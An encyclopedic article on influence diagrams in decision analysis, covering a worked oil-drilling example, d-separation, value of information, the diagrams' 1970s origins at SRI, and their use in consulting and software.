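# Influence diagrams: from decision analysis to causal models of agents

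## What an influence diagram is, with a worked example

An influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. Its nodes stand for a decision maker's choices, the things they are unsure about, and what they value. Its arrows show which uncertainties bear on which others, and what the decision maker will know at the time of each choice. The diagram comes with tables of probabilities and utilities, which a computer can use, once they are filled in, to work out the best course of action. Decision analysts at the Stanford Research Institute devised influence diagrams in the 1970s as an alternative to the decision tree. *Influence Diagrams* (Howard and Matheson, 2005), a reprint of their founding paper, describes a form that a computer can process and that people without technical training can read. Analysts have since drawn such diagrams for problems as different as environmental resource management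 and software development (Terho, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026).

### One problem, drawn twice

A driller holds a site that has oil with probability 0.3. In thousands of dollars, drilling pays 200 if there is oil and loses 70 if there is none, and not drilling pays 0. Before choosing, the driller receives a seismic report, which is positive with probability 0.8 if there is oil and 0.2 if there is none. The driller cares only about the average amount of money, so money and utility are the same here.

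This problem simplifies the oil wildcatter's problem, a standard exercise in decision analysis since Howard Raiffa's 1968 textbook. Fuller versions have more outcomes. In Harvard University's *Unit IV Case Study*, a dry hole loses $70,000, a "wet" hole pays $50,000, and a "soaking" hole pays $200,000. Each seismic sounding costs $10,000.

A decision tree sets out events in the order the driller meets them. The root is a fork for the report, which is either positive or negative. Each branch leads to a choice, drill or leave, and each choice leads to another fork, oil or no oil. The tree therefore has eight paths, each a complete scenario ending in a payoff.

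To fill in the tree, the driller needs the probability of a positive report and the probability of oil given each result. The problem doesn't state these, so the driller must derive them using Bayes' rule. A positive report has probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. Oil has probability 0.24 / 0.38 = 0.632 after a positive report and 0.06 / 0.62 = 0.097 after a negative one.

To solve the tree, we work backwards from its tips. Drilling is worth 100.5 on average after a positive report and −43.9 after a negative one, so the driller drills only if the report is positive. The whole tree is therefore worth 0.38 × 100.5 + 0.62 × 0 = 38.2.

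The influence diagram of the same problem has four nodes: Oil, Report, Drill and Utility. It also has four arrows:

- Oil → Report
- Report → Drill
- Oil → Utility
- Drill → Utility

The missing arrows are as informative as the ones drawn. There is no arrow from Oil to Drill, because the driller cannot see underground, and none from Drill to Oil, because drilling does not change what is in the rock. There is also no arrow from Report to Utility, because the report does not directly affect the payoff. The tables contain the numbers from the problem: 0.3 at Oil, 0.8 and 0.2 at Report, and the payoffs at Utility.

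*Decision Trees and Influence Diagrams* (Shenoy, 2009) shows why that last difference matters, using the example of a physician who sees a symptom and must decide whether to treat a disease. People find it easier to assess the probability of the symptom given the disease than the probability of the disease given the symptom, but the tree needs the second form because the physician sees the symptom first. Someone must therefore convert the probabilities with Bayes' rule before the tree is complete. With an influence diagram, a computer can do this conversion as part of solving the problem.

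### Nodes, arcs and policies

A chance node, usually drawn as an oval, is a random variable. Its parents are the nodes with arrows into it, and its table gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values. A decision node, drawn as a rectangle, is a variable that the decision maker sets. A utility node, often drawn as a diamond, holds a number for every combination of its parents' values. If a diagram has several utility nodes, the total utility is usually their sum.

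An arrow's meaning depends on the type of node it enters. An arrow into a chance node, called a relevance arc, means that the chance node's probabilities may depend on the value of the node the arrow comes from. An arrow into a decision node, called an information arc, means that the decision maker will know the value of the node it comes from when choosing. Arrows into a utility node only show what the utility is a function of, though Bielza, Gómez and Shenoy, in *A Review of Representation Issues and Modeling Challenges with Influence Diagrams*, classify them separately as functional arcs.

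An information arc means that the decision maker has a piece of information when deciding, but newcomers often read more into it. Shachter, in *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams*, warns against treating these arcs as a list of what the decision "depends upon", since a good decision depends on everything in the diagram, including the payoffs. The decision maker may also ignore the information, as *Information/Relevance Influence Diagrams* (2013) makes explicit. Only a direct arrow into the decision shows what the decision maker knows. Although a path of arrows leads from Oil through Report to Drill, the driller knows what the report says but not whether there is oil.

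The graph must also be acyclic, meaning no path of arrows leads back to its starting node. A decision maker therefore cannot, for example, observe the result of a choice before making it.

A policy is a rule that gives the choice at a decision node for each state of what the decision maker knows there. (With several decisions, an overall policy has one such rule for each.) The driller will know one of two things, a positive report or a negative one, and has two options in each case, which makes four policies. Once a policy is in place, every variable except the utility has a probability distribution. Qi, Zhang and Poole (2013), in *Solving Asymmetric Decision Problems with Influence Diagrams*, a paper that first appeared in 1994, write this distribution as a product with one factor for each node. For the driller, with δ for the policy, it is

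P(Oil, Report, Drill) = P(Oil) × P(Report | Oil) × δ(Drill | Report)

where δ is 1 for the option that the policy picks and 0 for the other. Drop the decision factors and what remains is the distribution of the chance variables with the decisions held fixed. In general that is the product, over all chance nodes, of the probability of each node given its parents. Here it is P(Oil) × P(Report | Oil), whatever the driller does.

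Holding a decision fixed differs from observing it. An onlooker who knows that the driller follows a sensible policy and sees the rig go up should raise the probability of oil from 0.3 to 0.632, even though the rig doesn't affect whether there is oil.

The expected utility of a policy is the average utility under this distribution. We calculate it by multiplying the probability of each combination of Oil and Drill by its payoff and adding the results. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected utility. The driller's four policies compare as follows.

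| Policy | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Never drill | 0 |
| Always drill | 0.3 × 200 − 0.7 × 70 = 11 |
| Drill only after a positive report | 0.24 × 200 − 0.14 × 70 = 38.2 |
| Drill only after a negative report | 0.06 × 200 − 0.56 × 70 = −27.2 |

The best figure must match the tree's, and it does, but this calculation doesn't require dividing by 0.38. A policy may also be random, such as tossing a coin after a negative report. Randomizing can't help the driller, because the expected payoff of a mixture of policies is a weighted average of their expected payoffs, which can't exceed the highest of them.

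### What the report is worth

If the arrow from Report to Drill is deleted, the driller must decide without seeing the report. The probabilities and payoffs stay the same, but the only policies left are to always drill or never drill, and the better of these has an expected utility of 11. With the arrow, the best policy has an expected utility of 38.2. The difference, 27.2, is the report's value of information, which is the gain in best expected utility from observing a variable before deciding.

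Without a report the driller would drill anyway, so a positive result doesn't change the decision. The entire gain of 0.56 × 70 − 0.06 × 200 = 27.2 comes from negative results, when the driller avoids drilling a hole that would lose money on average.

Suppose instead that someone adds an arrow from Oil to Drill. The driller now knows whether there is oil, drills exactly when there is, and earns 0.3 × 200 = 60 on average. Decision analysts call this case clairvoyance, and it is worth 49 more than choosing blind. Shachter's chapter points out that this difference is an upper bound on what any information about the oil could be worth, so a survey priced at 50 is not worth buying, however good it is.

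The value of information is never negative if the observation is free, because a decision maker who learns something can still make the same choice as before. At Harvard's price of 10 for a sounding, the driller should buy the report, for a net gain of 17.2.

Subtracting one expected utility from the other gives an exact price here only because utility equals money in this example. In general, the right price is the payment that leaves the decision maker indifferent between buying the information and not buying it. If the decision maker is risk-averse, that payment has to be subtracted from each outcome before computing utility, which may change how the gambles compare. Shachter (2013), in *Efficient Value of Information Computation*, first published in 1999, therefore treats the difference in value between the two diagrams as an approximation, even after conversion back into dollars.

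### Several decisions and no-forgetting

The driller makes only one decision, so there is no earlier decision to remember. The full wildcatter problem, which Bielza and colleagues draw as a diagram, has two decisions, first whether to run a seismic test and then whether to drill. The usual convention is no-forgetting, the assumption that the decision maker, at each decision, remembers every earlier decision and everything known when making it. The wildcatter therefore remembers, when deciding whether to drill, whether the test was run. In the graph, each decision node has among its parents all earlier decision nodes and all of their parents. Because these arrows follow from the assumption, people often leave them out of the drawing, and readers have to fill them in.

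The assumption requires the decisions to have a definite order, which a path of arrows through all of them guarantees. It suits one person working through one problem better than an organisation whose field office and head office decide separately and share only part of what they know. Terho and colleagues, who call it perfect recall, count it among the restrictive assumptions of the early solution methods, and some diagrams do without it.

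### Reading independence off the graph

Before anyone adds numbers, an influence diagram expresses most of its assumptions about the world through missing arrows. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, learning one of the two gives no further information about the other. The graph shows which conditional independences must hold. They all follow from three small patterns, and Shachter's chapter has an everyday example of each.

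A chain has the form X → Z → Y. For example, X, Z and Y could be a stock's price yesterday, today and tomorrow, with no arrow directly from yesterday to tomorrow. Yesterday's price then helps predict tomorrow's only if today's is unknown, so observing the middle variable, Z, blocks the chain.

In a fork, X ← Z → Y, two variables share a parent. For example, X and Y could be two spins of the same coin, and Z the kind of coin it is. The coin comes from a bag in which half the coins land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Before any spin, the chance of heads is 0.5. After one head, the chance of a second is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, because the first spin is evidence about the kind of coin. A fork, too, is open until someone observes the middle variable, Z. Once they know which kind of coin it is, the first spin gives them no further information about the second.

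Shachter recounts a costly mistake about this pattern. When firms bid for a contract, each bid is a separate noisy estimate of the same unknown value, so the value is the middle of a fork. Winning then suggests that the winner's own estimate was too high. For years, the accepted model of bidding instead assumed, without anyone noticing, that a firm that knows its own bid could learn nothing more about the contract's value from its rivals' bids. Oil companies had paid many extra millions of dollars for leases on the Gulf Coast before analysts found the mistake in 1971.

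The collider, X → Z ← Y, works the opposite way, because observing Z, or anything downstream of it, opens a path that was closed. For example, if two fair coins are tossed and a prize is awarded when they match, the result of one coin gives no information about the other. But someone who knows that the prize was won can infer the second coin's result from the first.

Real graphs contain all of these at once, and d-separation is the rule for combining them. The definition that follows is that of Geiger, Verma and Pearl (2013), in *d-Separation*, a paper from 1989, in slightly different words. A trail is any route between two nodes along arrows, in whichever direction the arrows point. Given a set of observed nodes, a trail is active if two conditions hold:

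- every collider on it is in the observed set or has a descendant there;
- no other node on it is in the observed set.

If no trail between X and Y is active, the observed set d-separates X from Y.

One of Shachter's stories exercises the whole rule. A visitor to a friend's house starts to sneeze, and either a cold or a cat allergy could be the cause. A cat would set off the allergy, and would also scratch the furniture. The trail from scratches to cold runs

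Scratches ← Cat → Allergy → Sneezing ← Cold

Until the sneezing is observed, the collider at Sneezing blocks this trail, so scratched furniture tells us nothing about whether the visitor has a cold. Observing the sneezing makes the trail active. The scratches then make a cat more likely, and because a cat would explain the sneezing, a cold becomes less likely. If the cat then walks in, the trail is blocked again at the fork at Cat, and the scratches provide no further information about the cold.

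Geiger and colleagues restate a theorem from earlier work by Verma, Geiger and Pearl that justifies the rule. If a set d-separates X from Y, then X and Y are independent given that set in every probability distribution that fits the graph. If it does not, they are dependent given that set in at least one such distribution. So a missing arrow is a firm claim of conditional independence, while an arrow that is present only allows dependence. For example, if the two coins are fair and the prize is for matching, each coin alone is independent of the prize, even though an arrow joins them. If one coin is slightly biased, the other coin is no longer independent of the prize. The algorithm in the same paper checks d-separation in time proportional to the number of arrows.

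A policy turns a decision node into an ordinary node with a table, so the d-separation rule also works for influence diagrams. In the drilling problem, Oil and Drill together d-separate Report from Utility. One trail runs through the fork at Oil and the other through the chain at Drill, so observing both nodes blocks both trails. The report would therefore be worth nothing to a driller who already knew about the oil, whatever the report's accuracy or the payoffs.

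### Why trees grow and diagrams stay small

Each yes-or-no variable added to a decision tree doubles the number of paths, so ten of them make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 scenarios. If all ten are chance variables, specifying their joint distribution takes 1,023 separate probabilities, since the probabilities must add up to 1 and the last one follows from the rest. The textbook chapter *The Bayesian Network Representation* points out that nobody could get so many numbers from a human expert, because most would be tiny and would describe events too specific for anyone to have a view on.

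A diagram needs numbers only for each node given its parents. A yes-or-no node with k yes-or-no parents needs 2ᵏ numbers. The first node in the order has no parents and the second has at most one, so if no node has more than two, ten nodes need at most 1 + 2 + 8 × 4 = 35 numbers. Fifty nodes need at most 195, while a full tree needs more than a million billion. Shenoy gives fifty variables as a size at which drawing the tree is impossible.

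The diagram needs fewer probabilities only because some arrows are missing. If every node had an arrow to every later one, ten yes-or-no variables would again require 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 probabilities. A small diagram can still require a large policy. A decision maker who sees nine yes-or-no results before choosing could see any of 512 combinations, and a policy must specify a choice for each. Under no-forgetting, the policy grows with each further decision, because the decision maker remembers all earlier observations and choices.

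### What the graph leaves out

We cannot prove from the graph alone that a piece of information is worth something, because its value also depends on the numbers. Suppose the drilling diagram stays the same, but the report is right only 55 per cent of the time, whether or not there is oil. The report is still evidence about the oil. But drilling is profitable on average whenever the probability of oil exceeds 70 / 270, or about 0.2593, and after a negative report the probability is still 0.2596. The driller therefore drills whatever the result, and the value of the report falls from 27.2 to zero. We can sometimes prove from the graph alone that information is worthless, as with the report for a driller who already knows whether there is oil.

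A relevance arc does not by itself mean that one thing causes another. According to *Appendix B*, a textbook account of influence diagrams, Howard came to prefer the word "relevance" to "influence" for this reason. Reading the arrows as causal requires further assumptions.

The graph also hides asymmetry, which occurs when different scenarios involve different variables or options. For example, if the driller can choose whether to order the report, a decision tree leaves out the fork for the result on the "no report" branch. An influence diagram includes the Report node whatever the driller chooses, so the node needs an artificial value, "no result", and every impossible combination needs a probability of zero.

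Qi and colleagues give the example of a man buying a used car who may have various parts of it tested first. The standard algorithms compute his best choice even for test results that he could never see. Bielza and colleagues count the scenarios for an electric utility that must choose between two designs of nuclear reactor and may first test the components of one of them. The decision tree has 21 scenarios, compared with 144 when the symmetric influence diagram is turned back into a tree. Researchers have proposed several extensions that store the asymmetry in the tables or in extra notation on the arrows. For a small problem with many such special cases, the tree is often still the better drawing.

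## How influence diagrams began, 1973 to 1984

### A region with too many scenarios

Analysts first used influence diagrams in 1973, to assess the value of intelligence. The Decision Analysis Group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) was studying political conflict in the Persian Gulf for the US Defense Intelligence Agency, to examine whether to allocate more resources to collecting information. Howard, Matheson and colleagues (2006) recall in *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective* that events in the region could unfold in too many ways for a conventional decision tree.

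The agency's question had the same form as the driller's question about the seismic report. Intelligence is valuable to a government if it might change what the government does. To put a number on that, an analyst needs a model of the government's options, the events that matter to it, and how reliably a report would reveal them. The driller's model has eight paths. A model of several governments, each reacting to the others over some years, has vastly more. SRI had already tried the approach on a small scale. The reference list of *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective* includes a 1972 pilot study, by Grum, North and Williams, of how to allocate intelligence resources in "the Tribnian situation". (Tribnia is a country full of informers in *Gulliver's Travels*.)

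At first the analysts wanted to make decision trees smaller, not to invent a new kind of diagram. They used coalescence, which means drawing each repeated part of a tree only once. In the nuclear-reactor problem that Bielza and colleagues use, for example, a conventional reactor succeeds with probability 0.98, whatever tests of the advanced design have shown. The full tree has four identical forks for the conventional reactor, one for the case without a test and one for each of the three possible test results. Coalescence replaces them with a single fork that has four branches leading to it.

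The savings are much greater for a long series of events. Suppose a government is friendly or hostile each year, and its attitude next year depends only on its attitude this year. Over ten years a full tree needs 1,023 probabilities, as for any ten yes-or-no variables. If the payoffs add up from year to year, a coalesced tree needs only two nodes for each year and 1 + 9 × 2 = 19 probabilities. Mathematicians call such a series a Markov process. In *Software Development for Decision Analysis*, Miller (1974) points out that a Markov process that runs forever would need an infinitely large tree without coalescence, but is fairly easy to analyse with coalescence.

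But an analyst can merge two parts of a tree only after working out which variables depend on which. Two variables are either dependent or independent, but Miller's group counted 18 different ways in which three could be related. In one of the odder ones, the earlier example of two fair coins and a prize for matching, any two of the variables are independent but together determine the third. Miller described graphical techniques for coalescence in an internal memorandum of October 1974, "Coalescence and Influence Diagrams".

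Howard and colleagues found that the diagrams also made it easier for analysts, experts and policy makers to communicate, a use the group had not planned.

### From a research contract to a chapter

In 1974 SRI began work on a $155,000 contract from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, to design computer aids for decision making. A review of more than fifty past SRI projects suggested where a computer would help most. Analysts had generally found it hardest to structure a problem and to evaluate a complex model. Miller's November 1974 progress report divides decision analysis into fourteen components, from eliciting probabilities to Monte Carlo simulation. Influence diagrams are not among them, and appear in the report only in the title of the memorandum on coalescence.

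The same report describes a problem that the diagrams would later solve. The computer programs of the time could evaluate a decision tree, but users had to calculate the tree's probabilities themselves. An analyst would often begin with what decision analysts call nature's tree, which puts uncertain events in the order that makes their probabilities easiest to assess. For the driller, that means oil first and the report second. Its four paths have these probabilities:

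- oil and a positive report, 0.24
- oil and a negative report, 0.06
- no oil and a positive report, 0.14
- no oil and a negative report, 0.56

The analyst then regrouped the paths by report to get the 0.38 and 0.62 that the decision tree needs. This takes a minute with two variables, but with twenty it is a lot of work and easy to get wrong.

In 1974 SRI handled this with a small programming language. The user typed in probabilities in whatever form was easiest to assess, then specified how to apply Bayes' rule to them. Miller admitted that this took a highly competent user, and that the group had not yet found a way for a non-technical decision maker to do it. With an influence diagram, the user doesn't have to specify how to apply Bayes' rule. In *Influence Diagram Retrospective*, Howard and Matheson (2005) describe their invention as a single diagram that replaced awkward manipulations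 of decision trees and nature's trees.

The DARPA contract led to a 1976 report, *Development of Automated Aids for Decision Analysis*, by Miller, Merkhofer, Howard, Matheson and Rice. Howard and Matheson then wrote the well-known paper on the diagrams. It came out as a technical report in 1981 and as a chapter in a collection that most later references date to 1984, published by the Strategic Decisions Group, a consulting firm. The paper was hard to find for two decades. Horvitz (2005) explains in *From the Guest Editor* that the journal *Decision Analysis* printed the original manuscript because no archival journal had published it.

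According to Bielza and colleagues, who rely on the 2006 comment, Miller invented the graphical convention, Howard coined the name, and the first paper from the work was classified. Readers usually credit the invention to the chapter's two authors. Howard and Matheson wrote the 2005 retrospective alone, and Merkhofer, Miller and North joined them in writing the comment a year later. The comment lists Miller as first author of the 1976 report, while *Influence Diagram Retrospective* lists Howard first, though that order is also alphabetical.

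### What the chapter contributed

By 1981 Howard and Matheson were presenting the diagram, which had earlier been an aid to drawing decision trees, as a description of a decision problem in its own right. It could serve both people and computers because an analyst could complete it in stages, which Howard and Matheson called relation, function and number.

Their example without uncertainty is a firm's profit. At the level of relation, profit depends on revenue and cost. At the level of function, profit equals revenue minus cost. At the level of number, all three have particular values. With uncertainty, the level of relation shows which variables depend on which. The level of function gives each variable's probabilities for each state of the variables it depends on, and the level of number gives the probabilities of the variables that depend on no others. An expert on Gulf politics can therefore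 argue about the arrows at the level of relation without knowing probability theory, and the analyst can later add numbers to the same drawing.

Howard and Matheson also set out when a diagram can be turned directly into a decision tree. This mattered at the time because computers still solved the tree. They defined a decision network as an influence diagram with no cycles, a definite order of decisions and no-forgetting. A diagram can be converted directly if it is a decision-tree network, which is a decision network where any node with a path of arrows to a decision also has an arrow directly into that decision.

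The drilling diagram fails this last condition. A path leads from Oil through Report to Drill, but no arrow leads directly from Oil to Drill. In a decision tree, whoever makes a choice knows everything that has happened earlier on the branch. If we drew the forks in the order of the arrows (Oil, Report, Drill), the driller would know about the oil when choosing, and the tree would give an expected utility of 60 instead of the correct 38.2.

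The remedy is to reverse the arrow between Oil and Report so that it runs from Report to Oil. The new tables contain the probabilities that the driller derived earlier with Bayes' rule. Only Report now comes before Drill, and it has an arrow into Drill, so the diagram is a decision-tree network and matches the driller's original tree fork by fork. Howard and Matheson treat a used-car buyer's decision in the same way. The buyer may have a car tested, sees the result, chooses a car, and only then discovers its condition, although the test result depends on that condition. Olmsted's 1983 thesis later used this operation, arc reversal, to solve diagrams without building a tree.

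In discussing clairvoyance, the chapter returns to the original purpose of valuing intelligence. It uses the same method as the earlier driller example, adding an arrow from Oil to Drill and solving the problem again.

This works only if the decision does not affect the variable that the clairvoyant reveals. Suppose we add a node called Strike, which represents whether the driller's well finds oil. Strike depends on both Oil and Drill, so an arrow from Strike to Drill would create a cycle. The clairvoyant's answer would also be ambiguous. "There will be no strike" could mean that the rock is dry, or only that the driller is not going to drill, and these call for different decisions.

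SRI's analysts had run into this difficulty by 1974, and Matheson presented a preliminary paper on it in Puerto Rico that October. According to Miller's report, the group concluded that when the probabilities of an uncertain quantity depend on the decision, more than one random variable must represent it. A driller choosing between two sites would need one variable for what a well at the first site would find and another for the second. Neither depends on which site the driller picks, so a clairvoyant can reveal either or both in advance, and each revelation has a value. Howard later built this idea into the canonical form, in which everything the decisions can change is a deterministic function of the decisions and of variables they cannot change.

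### From "influence" to "relevance"

For Howard and Matheson, an arrow between two uncertain variables meant that, given the information available, the probabilities of one may depend on the value of the other. This is weaker than the everyday sense of influence, in which one thing acts on another. The arrow describes somebody's knowledge as much as it describes the world. For example, suppose a diagram contains only two spins of the earlier coin from a mixed bag. A person who doesn't know which kind of coin it is should draw an arrow from the first spin to the second, while a person who does know should leave it out.

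The conversion to a tree makes the name "influence" still more awkward. Before the conversion, the arrow runs from Oil to Report, and "influence" seems a fair description because what is in the rock helps determine the seismic reading. Afterwards, the arrow runs from Report to Oil, even though the report has no effect on the oil. The two diagrams describe the same joint distribution, and "relevance" suits both because it is mutual.

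Howard argued for the change of name in "From Influence to Relevance to Knowledge", a paper for a May 1988 conference that was published in 1990. He later used the terms "relevance diagram" and "decision diagram" (*Appendix B*), but most other people kept "influence diagram".

The new word works well for arrows between two uncertain variables, but an arrow from a decision to an uncertain variable, such as the one from Drill to Strike, is hard to read as anything other than an effect of the decision. Reversing that arrow would mean that the driller learns about the strike before deciding whether to drill.

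### Pearl and Boutilier on the legacy

*Decision Analysis* reprinted the chapter in a 2005 special issue and asked researchers from several fields to assess its influence. Two computer scientists reached different conclusions about its effect on artificial intelligence. Pearl (2005), in *Influence Diagrams – Historical and Personal Perspectives*, judged that the original work had only a mild influence on automated reasoning. Boutilier (2005), in *The Influence of Influence Diagrams on Artificial Intelligence*, called its impact on AI research substantial.

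Pearl argues that graphical models are useful because they store probabilities in separate modules, come with systematic methods of construction, represent independences explicitly, and allow efficient inference. In his view, influence diagrams were introduced without a formal basis for these features. Bayesian networks, which resemble influence diagrams but have only chance nodes, were defined by these features and so became the focus of research. Bielza and colleagues, citing his article, add that AI researchers in the early 1980s had little contact with decision analysts and so developed d-separation and their own computational tools.

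Pearl helped lead that work, so he is not a neutral judge, but his case is strong on two of the four features. Howard and Matheson's readers knew that a missing arrow stood for an independence, but they had no general rule for finding every independence that a large graph implies, which d-separation later supplied. They also had no efficient way to compute with the diagram itself. They had to convert it into a tree, which brought back the growth in paths that had led SRI to the diagrams.

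Boutilier credits influence diagrams with giving AI researchers a model of decision making under uncertainty. A Bayesian network could not have filled this role by itself, because it has no decisions or utilities. He also credits the diagrams with less direct influences that he considers no less important. The works he cites include Koller and Milch's extension of the diagrams to several agents, and methods for large Markov decision processes, which are problems of choosing an action repeatedly as a situation changes. Horvitz, also an AI researcher, mentions two further uses in the field, in theoretical studies of causation and in building automated decision systems.

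The two judgements are compatible if Pearl's is about how machines came to reason with probabilities and Boutilier's is about how they came to choose actions. The timing also fits this reading. *Decision Analytic Networks in Artificial Intelligence*, published in *Management Science* in 1995, ten years before either of them wrote, describes two fields whose approaches had diverged. They had only recently found common ground in influence diagrams and belief networks, another name for Bayesian networks. By then ideas were also moving from AI to decision analysis, since the article warns practising decision analysts that they may not know about the theory coming out of AI.

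Outside AI and decision analysis, influence diagrams spread more slowly. Bielza and colleagues cite Pauker and Wong's finding that decision trees still dominated the medical literature. They also report Pearl's explanation that economists and social scientists kept using their older path diagrams because they estimate the numbers in a diagram from data, whereas Howard and Matheson had designed influence diagrams around expert judgement.

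## Influence diagrams in decision consulting, from the 1980s on

### Drawing a diagram with a client

Consultants usually build an influence diagram in a meeting with the client, working backwards from the result that the client cares about. *Decision Analysis for the Professional* (McNamee and Celona, 2008) describes the version of this method that developed at Stanford and SRI. SmartOrg, a firm where Matheson also worked, published the book, so it is a good guide to how the inventors' circle used the method.

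The facilitator begins by writing down the uncertainty the client would most like to resolve, often profit, and drawing an oval around it. The facilitator then asks the client what else it would help to know in order to resolve it. The answer gets its own oval, with an arrow into the first. The facilitator repeats the question for each new oval until adding another would no longer help anyone understand the problem. Along the way, the facilitator adds decisions as rectangles and changes the original oval to an octagon, these authors' symbol for a utility node.

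Starting the diagram from the result forces people to agree on what they are trying to maximise. McNamee and Celona find that a surprising amount of confusion in firms comes from never having settled this. Some facilitators save time by bringing a small ready-made diagram to the meeting, but then the participants miss the chance to develop their understanding as the diagram is drawn.

The procedure can point an arrow in an inconvenient direction, as it does in the drilling problem. The driller would most like to know the profit. Knowing whether there is oil would help most with that, and the seismic report would help the driller judge whether there is oil. Followed strictly, the procedure therefore puts an arrow from Report to Oil, the reverse of the original diagram. Both diagrams are correct, but the driller knows the probabilities for the original and would have to calculate those for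 the new one. A good facilitator notices this and reverses the arrow before asking for numbers.

Each variable must also pass the clarity test, which McNamee and Celona call the clairvoyance test. A variable is clearly defined if a clairvoyant who can see any fact, including future ones, but has no expertise or judgement, could state its value at once without asking anything first. "Production costs in 2010" fails because the clairvoyant would need to know whether to adjust for inflation and whether to include depreciation and fixed costs. "Oil" in the drilling problem also fails, because it doesn't specify whether a trace counts or only enough to pay for the well. Two geologists who give different probabilities of oil may only have different quantities in mind.

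Once the definitions are clear, the facilitator asks for probabilities as numbers. In the book's running example, a partly fictional instrument maker called Positronics is bidding for a contract against one rival. The head of marketing says the rival is "quite likely" to bid higher, meaning a chance of 60 to 80 per cent, but the president had taken the phrase to mean 90 to 95 per cent.

An analyst can quickly assess a quantity such as cost by asking for three values: a low one with a 10 per cent chance that the true value is lower, a middle one, and a high one with a 10 per cent chance that the true value is higher. The analyst then gives them probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Most people choose ranges that are too narrow, so McNamee and Celona advise asking about the extremes before the best guess.

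### A case: which medical device to develop

One of the book's teaching cases follows a diagram from the first meeting to a recommendation. Medequip, a maker of medical equipment, has a diagnostics business with two ageing products, DiagStatic and DiagRF. Its manager, Laura, has a budget request to submit and three strategies to choose from:

- sell both existing products for as long as possible and develop nothing
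- upgrade DiagRF, using its current design
- develop a completely new DiagStatic

The group chose to maximise the net present value (NPV) of future cash flow, a measure that gives money less weight the later it arrives. When asked what they would most like to know about NPV, they immediately said market share. When asked about market share, they named the selling price, the competition, the devices' features, the launch date and the market trend.

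Some of the answers changed as the group discussed them. "Selling price" had meant both the target that designers and marketers agree on before development and the price the market sets years later, and only the second is uncertain. Features turned out not to be uncertain, since the choice of strategy determines them. A design engineer then pointed out that the new DiagStatic might be too difficult to build, so the group added a node for technical success.

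The first full diagram had 18 nodes. The group cut it to nine, dropping some effects as too small and leaving others, such as competition, to be considered when estimating market share. This is a small example. According to McNamee and Celona, a diagram for a complex problem can grow to 50 or 60 nodes. General considerations then reduce it to 10 or 20, and sensitivity analysis reduces it further to between 5 and 10.

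Sensitivity analysis means running a model with each variable in turn at its low value and then its high value, while the others stay at their middle values. The facilitator did this with a spreadsheet. The new DiagStatic's peak market share, which could be anywhere from 10 to 40 per cent, accounted for roughly 60 per cent of the uncertainty in NPV. Seven uncertain variables remained for the three strategies together. Six had three values each, set by the quick method, and the seventh was technical success, which the design staff gave a probability of 0.9.

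The facilitator then converted the diagram into a decision tree and solved the tree. The new DiagStatic had the highest expected NPV, at $25 million. The DiagRF upgrade was worth $22 million in the book's text and $23 million in its charts, and developing nothing was worth $13 million. The new DiagStatic was also the most uncertain choice, with possible values from $9 million to $55 million.

It was worth $27 million if the design worked and $11 million if it didn't. If Medequip knew in advance that the design would fail, it would upgrade DiagRF instead and be about $12 million better off. The probability of failure was 0.1, so finding out beforehand was worth about $1.2 million. Like the driller's seismic report, this information was valuable because it could change the decision.

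The expected NPV of the new DiagStatic ranged from $20 million to $29 million, depending on the trend in selling prices. The new DiagStatic was the best choice whatever the trend, so knowing the trend early would not have changed the decision, and its value of information was zero.

When the designers saw the figure for technical success, they said a few weeks' work could settle most of the question cheaply. Laura couldn't wait that long, and planned to submit the request for the new DiagStatic with a fallback in case the design proved infeasible.

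Laura and the facilitator also noticed that they had never considered developing both products, which looked attractive even though it would strain the development staff. Sensitivity analysis could not have revealed this option, because every calculation compared only the three strategies the group had thought of.

### Mapping what experts know

The driller's trouble with the direction of the arrow is common, because people's knowledge rarely comes in the order a diagram needs. Howard took up the problem in *Knowledge Maps* (1989), which uses influence diagrams to collect scattered information from people and put it into a computer. A knowledge map is a diagram of what one person or a group knows about an uncertain subject.

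Normally an expert must give probabilities for each variable after the variables with arrows into it. Sometimes no such order matches the questions the expert is comfortable answering. Howard's remedy is a redundant knowledge map, which the analyst and the expert assess repeatedly. If the question doesn't need a complete joint distribution, they can use separate maps, called disjoint maps. In simple cases, a spreadsheet can do the calculations.

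Risk communication researchers also draw influence diagrams of expert knowledge, to work out what to tell the public about a hazard. Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed this approach. They draw the diagram with specialists, then hold open-ended interviews with lay people and compare their beliefs with the diagram. They use a questionnaire to estimate how common each gap or mistake is, then write a leaflet that addresses the important ones and test it on readers.

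One of their subjects was radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground. It decays within days, so a homeowner can solve the problem by stopping more from getting in, but some people believed that it contaminates a house permanently. The diagram helps show why this mistake is worth correcting. Homeowners who think nothing can remove radon have little reason to test for it, because no result would change what they do.

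### The software

Several commercial programs brought the diagrams into firms. In Analytica, the user draws nodes and arrows and types a formula into each node, choosing from the variables whose arrows lead there. If a formula uses another variable, the program adds the missing arrow. Lumina Decision Systems, which makes Analytica, has extended the diagrams to cope with large models. A node can open into a further diagram, so a model with thousands of variables remains readable. A node can also hold a table, such as sales by region, product and year. A diagram can contain a loop if one arrow in the loop carries a time lag. For example, this year's marketing budget can affect market share and revenue, which affect next year's budget.

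DPL lets an analyst work with an influence diagram and a decision tree of the same problem together. GeNIe and Hugin handle Bayesian networks as well as influence diagrams. They solve influence diagrams in different ways, and Terho and colleagues point out a limitation of each. GeNIe assumes no-forgetting, while Hugin may miss the best policy in some diagrams without it. Terho and colleagues also attribute the popularity of influence diagrams partly to the wide choice of software.

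### Do the diagrams help?

Howard and Matheson designed influence diagrams to be easy for "people in all walks of life" to understand. In 2005 they called the diagrams ubiquitous, but Horvitz noted in the same issue of *Decision Analysis* that decision trees remained popular. There is little direct evidence on whether people who use influence diagrams make better decisions.

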